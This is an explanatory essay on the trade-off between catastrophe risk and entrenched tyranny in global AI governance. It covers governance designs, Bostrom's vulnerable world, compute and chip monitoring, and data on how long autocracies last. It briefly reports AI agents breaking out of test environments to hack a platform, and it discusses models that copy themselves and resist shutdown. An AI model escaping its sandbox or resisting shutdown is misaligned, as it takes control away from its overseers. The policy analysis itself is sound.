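# Catastrophe Risk and Lock-in Risk in the Global Governance of AI

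## The two risks and the three designs

The global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of rules, agreements and institutions through which states and companies try to manage AI across borders. It is young and mostly voluntary. Some people want it to become far stronger, because they think one careless or hostile developer could bring disaster on everyone and only an authority over all developers could prevent that. Others fear such an authority, arguing that if it can stop any state or company from building dangerous AI, it can also stop anyone from removing it from power.

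A government that wants to build a forbidden AI system will hide the work, and if inspectors find it, the government may defend it with arms. To stop such a government reliably, an authority has to be able to detect what governments hide and defeat their forces. People who wanted to overthrow the authority would also have to prepare in secret, gather resources and eventually resist, so the same means would work against them, however good their cause. Immanuel Kant feared in the eighteenth century that a universal state would become despotic, and the atomic bomb revived the argument in the 1940s.

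This reasoning has a gap. The ability to monitor chip factories and data centres does not give anyone the power to break a general strike or annul an election. How far power over AI extends to everything else depends on how much control the dangerous kinds of AI require. They could require a great deal if Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is right that some technologies wreck any civilisation that polices them loosely.

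### Catastrophe, lock-in and tyranny

*Catastrophe risk* is the chance that AI kills a large share of humanity, or permanently disempowers it, through misuse, accident, war or loss of control. An example of misuse is a terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI model's help. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals nobody chose for them and people can no longer stop them.

*Lock-in* is a political order that lasts for a very long time and that the people living under it cannot undo. The order need not be bad. For example, a world constitution that protected everyone's rights and that no majority could ever repeal would be lock-in. *Entrenched global tyranny* is the lock-in of oppressive rule over the whole world.

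*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses an idea similar to entrenched global tyranny. It defines totalitarianism as a form of autocracy that enforces the whole population's complete subservience to the state, and calls it "stable" if the regime lasts for centuries or millennia. An entrenched global tyranny need not demand total subservience, but it must cover the whole world, whereas stable totalitarianism could take hold in a single large country and leave the rest of the world free. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy and the Khmer Rouge, but a global tyranny would be harder to escape because there would be no foreign armies to overthrow it.

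If AI systems that no human controls come to rule over people, that is a catastrophe of lost control, while a dictator using AI systems to rule is tyranny. 80,000 Hours describes a case between the two risks, in which a dictator instructs an AI system to keep enforcing the same regime after the dictator's death, and the system does so indefinitely. This is still tyranny because a human ruler chose the regime, though the people living under it might not be able to tell the difference.

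The usual reason for ranking a form of government beside human extinction comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever rebuilds. So would what Ord calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible condition. Ord allows that such a world could come about when nobody wants it, or even when most people do. In the kind called entrenched tyranny, a few people impose it on the rest.

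On this view, the number of victims is only part of the harm. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, but then the regime fell and Cambodians could rebuild. If such a regime ruled every country and never fell, all later generations would also be its victims. 80,000 Hours judges this outcome to be as bad as extinction or worse.

Treating extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad is a moral judgement that a reader may reject, since people under a tyranny still have lives and most would presumably rather have them than not. It is also less certain that tyranny would be unrecoverable. Extinction is final, but the permanence of a regime is a forecast, and every past forecast of that kind whose end date has passed has been wrong.

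### Anarchy, hierarchy and the monopoly of force

The designs that follow rely on three terms from the study of international relations. The first, *anarchy*, means the absence of any authority above states. States can be at peace under anarchy, as Norway and Sweden have been for two centuries, even though no common government could punish either for attacking the other. But when one state breaks a promise to another, no higher authority can enforce it, so the wronged state must choose whether to complain, retaliate, find allies or fight. States therefore hesitate to give up anything, such as a weapon or a lead in AI, that they would need if others cheated.

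*Hierarchy* is the opposite arrangement, in which one party has the right to command and the others have a duty to obey. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) made the two terms standard. It placed hierarchy inside states and anarchy between them. Later scholars, including David Lake, found a good deal of hierarchy between states as well, where a weaker country accepts a stronger one's orders on defence or trade but remains formally independent and keeps its seat at the United Nations (UN).

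Max Weber defined a state by its *monopoly of force*, meaning that it successfully claims the sole right to use violence, or to license others to use it, within its territory. Criminals also use violence, but without that right, and the police normally defeat them. No organisation holds such a monopoly over the world.

### Confederal, hegemonic and world-state designs

Most proposals for governing AI can be classified by who holds the armed force, who can veto a decision, who can leave, and who can change the rules.

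In a *confederal design*, states keep their own forces and their right to leave, and give limited powers to a common body. The body may set standards, send inspectors and publish what they find. If a member defies it, the other members decide whether to act.

In a *hegemonic design*, one state, or a coalition led by one state, makes and enforces the rules for everyone. Other countries keep their governments, and perhaps their armies, but they cannot defeat the leader or outvote it. The leader might rule by force. It might also control something the others need, such as advanced chips, and sell it only to those who comply.

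A *world state* is a single authority with a legitimate monopoly on organised force over the whole world. Present-day countries might survive as provinces with wide powers of their own, like the states in a federation.

| | Confederal design | Hegemonic design | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds force? | Each member state | The leading state, far ahead of the rest | The world authority alone |
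| Who can veto? | Each state, at least over new obligations of its own | The leading state | Whoever the constitution names; no country by mere strength |
| Who can leave? | Any member, usually after notice | The leader freely, the others at a price the leader sets | Nobody, unless the constitution allows it and the authority honours it |
| Who can change the rules? | The members together, often only by unanimity | The leading state | Whoever controls the amending procedure: voters, a legislature or a ruler |

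Real institutions combine features of different designs. The UN is confederal in that it has no army of its own and borrows troops from its members. But five states can each block binding Security Council resolutions and amendments to the UN Charter, so the other 188 members cannot change the rules without the consent of all five. Although the Charter has no provision for leaving, Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and returned the next year.

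Bostrom's term *singleton* can apply to more than one of the designs in this table. A singleton is any world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. Bostrom defined it by what it can do and left its form open, so it could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system, or even a set of universal norms that includes effective means of enforcing itself. It could also use its supremacy only to uphold a short list of rules.

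A world state is a singleton if it can put down any rebellion, but not if it is unstable and facing civil war. A hegemonic design becomes a singleton when the leader gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. A confederation whose members can leave and arm themselves is not a singleton. It might become one if its common rules grew so strong that no member could escape them, but it would then be a confederation in name only.

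A singleton need not be tyrannical, and it does not always amount to lock-in. A democratic world state would not be locked in if its citizens could vote to break it up and the authority would obey. But an authority powerful enough to defeat every threat could also defy the vote, so the citizens would be relying on the people in command to stand aside.

### The calls for control in 2026

For most of the past decade these were questions for philosophers and a few specialists, but in September 2026 they reached the UN. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers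 share models. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

Two days earlier the office of the President of the Republic of Finland had published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission signed. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones.) Neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Under the four questions, that institution would fall at the mild end of the confederal column, because it would command no force, and nothing in the call would take away a state's veto or keep a state from leaving.

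The United States still objected. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Kratsios was objecting to where a weak institution might lead, so pointing out that the institution is weak does not answer him. China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The two powers did reach a narrow deal of their own on AI incidents.

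Events since then have been similarly modest. On 9 November, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. National authorities remain responsible for oversight. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework by next year, backed by independent oversight. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) mentions no way to compel a state that refuses.

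Campaigners want more than this. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers in both the United States and the United Kingdom have introduced bills to ban it. The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would keep a ban in place until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The declaration's next heading is "Avoiding Concentration of Power", so at least one campaign for a ban is concerned about both risks.

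A ban protects people only if it holds everywhere that someone could build the forbidden system. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asks every country to adopt national measures: licences, liability, a halt to the most dangerous work, and the exclusion of companies that break the rules from its market. Exclusion can influence foreign companies that want to sell there, but it has little effect on a government that builds AI for its own army. Whether a ban can stay confederal or needs something stronger depends on what happens to that government.

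### Three claims about tyranny

People who warn against strong global governance make three different claims, often in one breath, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that strong governance *can* become tyranny. One believable path is enough to establish this, and 80,000 Hours describes one in which states peacefully hand powers to an international body to contain a dangerous technology, and a totalitarian faction later takes the body over, much as such factions have taken over democracies. Someone can accept this claim without opposing institutions with strong enforcement powers, which 80,000 Hours itself thinks might be necessary.

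A stronger claim is that strong governance makes tyranny more likely than the alternatives do. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated the probability of something close to this, in figures that 80,000 Hours reproduces. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one.

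The 250-fold gap is a weaker case for keeping many countries than it looks. The figures are an expert's guesses, as Caplan says, and one of his two conditions is that the number of countries never falls, which means that no country has conquered another. Rejecting a global authority does not guarantee that. Without an authority, one state might win the race for advanced AI and subdue the rest, which is another of the routes to lasting tyranny that 80,000 Hours describes. A fair comparison would weigh the tyrannies that a strong authority might cause against those it might prevent, which Caplan's two conditions do not do.

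The boldest claim is that strong governance *unavoidably* leads to tyranny, so that every reduction in catastrophe risk raises the risk of tyranny. A single workable design that reduced catastrophe risk without raising the risk of tyranny would refute this claim. Caplan's figures don't support it, since he puts the chance of a thousand-year totalitarian regime at only one in four even under a single world government.

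## How much control dangerous AI would require

How much power an authority over AI would need depends on how easily people could build dangerous AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the same question about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck, not good policy.

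The atomic bomb was a grey ball because it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines what would have followed if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Closing every American physics department would not have stopped scientists abroad from making the same discovery, and people would have hidden glass if the government had confiscated it. In the better of the two futures he describes, many cities are lost, and the authorities keep order in the rest with informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions.

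### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

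The default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting illegally, even in ways that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Most want things like money, status and comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

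Bostrom then sorts the ways in which such a world could be vulnerable, and names each after an example:

- *Easy nukes* (Type-1): a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring disaster. Ease and destructiveness trade off. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.
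- *Safe first strike* (Type-2a): only a few powerful actors can cause the devastation, but they have strong incentives to do it. The Cold War might have gone this way if submarines had been easy to track, because whichever side attacked first could then have destroyed the other's means of retaliation.
- *Worse global warming* (Type-2b): a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.
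- *Surprising strangelets* (Type-0): a technology carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. Everyone would have agreed to go ahead, and everyone would have been wrong.

Other remedies are weak or partial. Stopping all invention would itself be a disaster. Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation, would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one such person or thousands. If every order of magnitude is equally likely for the number required, halving the number of willing people reduces the risk only slightly, because a factor of two is just 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). That is 10 percent of a range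 three orders wide and 5 percent of a range six orders wide.

That leaves two "governance gaps". States lack the capacity for *preventive policing*, which means stopping almost anyone before they carry out a forbidden act. The world also lacks *global governance* strong enough to make governments join and keep an agreement that they have powerful reasons to reject or break. Neither would be enough alone, because a government that polices its own people could still launch a first strike, and global governance would not stop a lone attacker whom no government noticed.

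Some dangers would require both close surveillance within states and an authority above them. If one person with the right pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to watch its people closely enough to catch that person. A state might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, however admirable in other respects, to a failed state that shelters terrorists, and concludes that a higher authority would have to make it comply.

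Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. Software classifies the wearer's hand movements and surroundings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. For a little over eight billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year.

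The paper gives a reason for building these powers that is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but it does not quite recommend building them. Bostrom says he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides, partly because they are well known, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He later lists a few. Despots could use the same tools to protect themselves from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that could be "game over for political progress". He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides.

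Bostrom also points out that the hypothesis justifies powers only for suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns and for settling disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. But the tools have much broader uses, since a camera that can recognise bomb-making can also record a meeting of the opposition. Nor does the hypothesis require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else.

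### Where AI fits

AI could bring several of these dangers. A model that guides an amateur through making a pathogen would be a case of easy nukes. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might one day make a first strike attractive. Loss of control can arise much as in another of his examples, in which Manhattan Project scientists find a 1 percent chance that their bomb will ignite the atmosphere. They want ten more years to study the risk, but they fear that Hitler will not wait that long.

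AI developers reason in a similar way today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The incentive is similar to that in the 1 percent bomb case, but this case is milder because Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

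A race among a few AI developers calls for much less policing than Bostrom's "easy nukes" do. Restricting materials is useless when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, but Bostrom calls it a great way to mitigate some other threats. For now, the most capable AI is one of those threats. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Few organisations have that many GPUs, and those that do cannot easily hide them, so an authority could watch only those organisations.

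Once a model exists, a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. Training takes far more, which is the main reason proposals for control concentrate on training. How much control the world needs therefore depends heavily on whether the control comes before or after somebody has trained the dangerous model.

### What an authority would have to see and stop

**Chip production** is the easiest part to control. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. An authority could count new chips as they leave the factory and track them to their buyers. Barnett thinks a way to make chips without enormous plants is unlikely to emerge in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

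**Data centres** are harder to control, because customers already own many chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but smugglers leave no records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and keep some at secret military sites. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored buildings. Each would also have to convince its rivals that it had no large hidden stock, which is difficult even for an honest government.

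Inside the monitored buildings, the authority would have to tell large training runs from ordinary use. It would forbid runs above a set amount of computation and allow smaller or narrowly specialised ones. Ideally, monitoring equipment would identify forbidden runs without revealing much else about the work. If states did not trust the equipment, they could open all their workloads to one another's inspectors. As a last resort, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but then nobody would benefit from them.

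Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest thing to control. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model would have no way to prove it to a rival. Barnett therefore wants to stop such models before anyone trains them. If that failed, the authority would have to check what even small clusters were running. If the model could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, a RAND report that Barnett cites considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to knock out electronics on the ground.

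An authority would also have to restrict some research. If scientists kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips, a limit on computation would soon have little effect. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so a government could hardly recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But interviews would reveal little once AI systems did most of the research.

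Of these five tasks, restricting research looks most like what an oppressive state does. Counting chips affects a few companies, but limiting which ideas people may pursue, and having officials ask them about it, affects freedoms that matter well beyond AI. Barnett would restrict only research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines the limits, but thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a rule of this kind.

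### Current proposals and the powers they need

The mildest proposal needs no authority and relies instead on laboratories' promises, which nobody could enforce. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to Kaplan's (2026) summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory could adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

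Amodei goes further and asks for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's. The law would also give government a role in setting the pace of frontier AI development and put a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14.

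Even this law would require close inspection of a company's internal work, because a regulator can count data centres from outside but cannot see whether engineers are using their latest model to design the next one. The plan would, however, leave considerable power where it is now, with several legislatures and many courts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that federal law should be mainly a floor, with American states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

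The law's weakness is that it could bind only developers in countries that pass it. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz supports those controls but considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the danger. If he is right, the plan carries fairly little risk of tyranny partly because it does too little to prevent catastrophe.

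In 2025 MIRI set out four scenarios for how governments might deal with advanced AI, in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*:

- In *Light-Touch*, governments mostly leave companies alone.
- In *US National Project*, the American government builds the strongest AI itself and uses it to control everyone else's development.
- In *Threat of Sabotage*, rival powers hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.
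- In *Off Switch and Halt*, the scenario MIRI prefers, countries jointly build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then stop it.

States could build an off switch for AI, by registering chips and installing monitors, without ever using it. Barnett's central recommendation is that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring equipment and talk to rivals, so that they could restrain AI if they later decided to. Bostrom considers the same idea for surveillance, a system that states build in advance and leave mostly idle. Whoever inherited such a system could use it without having to build it, and Bostrom admits that it might make oppression more likely even while idle.

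| Proposal | Whom it binds | What the enforcer must see | What the enforcer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits (Pachocki) | Developers that volunteer | Nothing; developers report on themselves | Nothing |
| National law (Amodei) | Developers in one country | Work inside the laboratories | Use of a new model to build the next, for a time |
| *Threat of Sabotage* | Rival powers | Each other's leading projects, by spying | A project, by attacking it |
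| *Off Switch and Halt* | Every country with many AI chips | Chip factories, data centres, training runs and some research | Large training runs, and research that would get round the limit |
| Control after a dangerous model spreads | Anyone with a few GPUs | What small clusters are running | Forbidden uses of the model |
| High-tech Panopticon (Bostrom) | Everyone | Nearly everything people do | Almost any forbidden act |

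The table omits *US National Project* because it doesn't fit this kind of ranking. It requires nothing from an international body, yet would give one government more power than any other scenario would. The largest step in the table comes after *Off Switch and Halt*, because in the rows below it an authority has to deal with the public, rather than mainly with governments, companies and specialists.

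### Why the controls may have to tighten

A regime that begins high in the table may have to move down it, because algorithms improve and the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. If a run takes 10,000 chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run of the same length on the same kind of chip will need 10,000 / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> chips after *t* years. If *r* is 3, the requirement falls by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 in five years, to about 41 chips.

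Estimates of *r* range from 3 to 60, according to Barnett. The middle column below uses 10 as an illustration.

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 123 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed threshold therefore eventually stops working. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025, on which Barnett bases the regime, requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips in the example were H100s, the dangerous run would fall below that threshold in the sixth year at the slow rate and in the second year at the fast rate. The authority could lower the threshold, but it would then have to find and inspect far more buildings. Barnett writes that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible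 if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model.

The newest evidence on speed is a set of measurements that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

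That does not mean *r* is seven times higher, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computation. If so, part of the jump came from larger runs, which are the easiest to detect, and the rest should be averaged over the slower years before it.

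A lasting acceleration would be more worrying. The Straits Times reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If algorithms alone advanced at double speed, each year would bring two years of progress, so a yearly factor of 3 would become 9. After three years, the run in the example would then need about 14 chips instead of 370.

The table may also exaggerate the trend. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a very large run four times as efficient and a small run only 1.1 times as efficient. Davidson's subject is whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but the same fact affects hidden clusters. If researchers measure progress on the largest runs, part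 of that progress will be useless to somebody with 41 chips, who would need more chips than the table suggests, though the direction of the trend stays the same.

An authority might limit results instead of chips, for example by capping how low a model's loss may go. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so the cap would miss gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that models with the same perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, gained capability at about half the rate of the best open models (52 percent, with a 95 percent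 interval from 35 to 75). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

So the authority would also have to monitor reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but says a full regime would have to make up for its drawbacks when used as a limit. Each extra measure lets officials see more of what developers do.

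Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the chance to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each is. Four are reversible, including states refusing inspection. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can find them. Five are almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient approach to AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can survive without human help. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act early.

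If this is right, delay worsens the conflict between the two risks. Governments that act while dangerous runs need thousands of chips could rely on inspecting a few hundred buildings. If they wait until a few dozen chips are enough, they may have to choose between extensive surveillance and surveillance that doesn't work. But acting early also creates powers before anyone has shown that they are necessary, a drawback the argument can obscure. If the threshold keeps falling, the officials who hold those powers will have a continuing reason to ask for more.

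### Chips and uranium

Supporters of an international regime often cite nuclear inspection as a model. The LessWrong essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* objects that chips are not like uranium, and that measures harsh enough to hold AI back could themselves cause an irrevocable disaster.

Uranium and AI do differ in ways that affect how well each can be controlled. Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the uranium a simple bomb needs, but nobody has found a minimum number of chips for a given AI capability. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while companies in almost every industry want AI chips. Stolen uranium is also missing from the store, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, perhaps without a trace.

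Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Many countries mine uranium, and a government can hide an enrichment plant underground. Nobody has hidden an advanced chip factory, and building one requires machines and materials from a few foreign suppliers. An authority can intervene in this concentrated supply chain with little effect on ordinary people. This works best on future chips, but does little about chips already in use and nothing about better algorithms that make those chips more dangerous.

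Defenders of inspection also reply that monitoring does not require spying. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches one method, which leaves out personal computers. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model. Inspectors pick some chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the log of the training that produced them. They then repeat parts of the training to check that the log is genuine. They learn whether the developer followed the rules and little else about its business.

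This answers one part of the worry well. Unlike the freedom tag, the method does not show inspectors what people write, buy or plan, so they would find it hard to use for persecution. But the equipment is not ready. Barnett says it must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. The method also works only while dangerous training requires large clusters, because inspectors would have no fingerprints to read from a few unregistered chips.

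Private inspection also does not settle who acts on a violation. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases states might need military force to disrupt a forbidden project, and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would be worried enough to follow through. That is doubtful, since several governments greatly feared a North Korean bomb and still did not go to war to prevent it. An authority that knew very little about anyone's private life could still need enough force to defeat a state. The limit on its mandate, not the design of its sensors, would keep it from using that force for other purposes.

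### Defence in place of surveillance

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), rejects Bostrom's remedy and argues that defensive technology can replace surveillance. If a vaccine stops a pathogen, nobody has to find the person who releases it. Such defence is attractive because it protects people without giving anyone power over them.

Bostrom agrees with part of this. He recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He thinks a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable. But he doubts that defence is enough where it is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

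Tabarrok's view is strongest for pathogens and cyberattacks. Clean indoor air and quick vaccines would limit any outbreak, whoever caused it. In computer security, AI already helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, and Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But defenders need time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems after postponing work on its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay freed people for the job. Some control over the pace of AI may therefore be needed for defence to keep up.

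Better defence can make things worse between rival states. The superpowers reached some stability in the 1960s because each could strike back after an attack. A perfect missile shield on one side would have left the other unable to retaliate, making a first strike safe for the side with the shield. Rivals in this position need an agreement they can trust, which shields do not provide.

A defence against loss of control would have to withstand an AI system that may be better than its makers at finding weaknesses. Other AI systems could help, but people would need good grounds for trusting those as well. The last resort RAND considered, an electromagnetic pulse, might fail against a shielded data centre and would do enormous harm to everyone nearby. For this danger, preventing the training run is more reliable than defending against the resulting model. It is also less intrusive than hunting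 for the model afterwards, as long as training still needs thousands of chips.

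## How autocratic regimes last and how they end

An authority powerful enough to stop dangerous AI would be far more worrying if nobody could remove it once it turned oppressive. No regime has ruled the whole world, so the closest evidence comes from autocracies that ruled single countries. Political scientists have recorded when these regimes began, who brought them down and what replaced them.

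### How long most autocracies last

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) list the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its basic rules, written or not, about which group the leaders come from and who can influence them. By this definition Iran had two regimes, the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the clerical government that followed, although it was an autocracy throughout.

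The median regime lasted 14 years, but the length depended heavily on who held power. The median was 8 years both for *military* regimes, in which officers rule together and restrain one another, and for *personal* regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Monarchies and dominant-party regimes lasted much longer.

Rulers' expectations about what will happen to them after losing office affect whether they negotiate an exit. In personal dictatorships, 69 percent of ousted leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in party regimes. Personal dictators therefore seldom negotiate, and force played a part in more than 80 percent of their regimes' collapses. Officers in military regimes can return to their barracks, and these regimes ended more often through negotiation than by force.

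Geddes and colleagues also calculated the *hazard rate* for each kind of regime, which is the chance that a regime that has lasted until now will end in a given year. It was about 13 percent for military regimes and 2 percent for monarchies, though there were only 19 monarchies. If the 2 percent rate held steady, a monarchy would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Lock-in would require the rate to stay very close to zero.

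More than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed were followed by another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader brought democracy. Unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule in a country lasted a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. For people living under a tyranny, this may matter more than the shorter figure for individual regimes. Fewer than one in five forced collapses led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. This comparison doesn't control for other differences between the countries, so it cannot prove that force was the cause.

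### Why revolutionary regimes last longer

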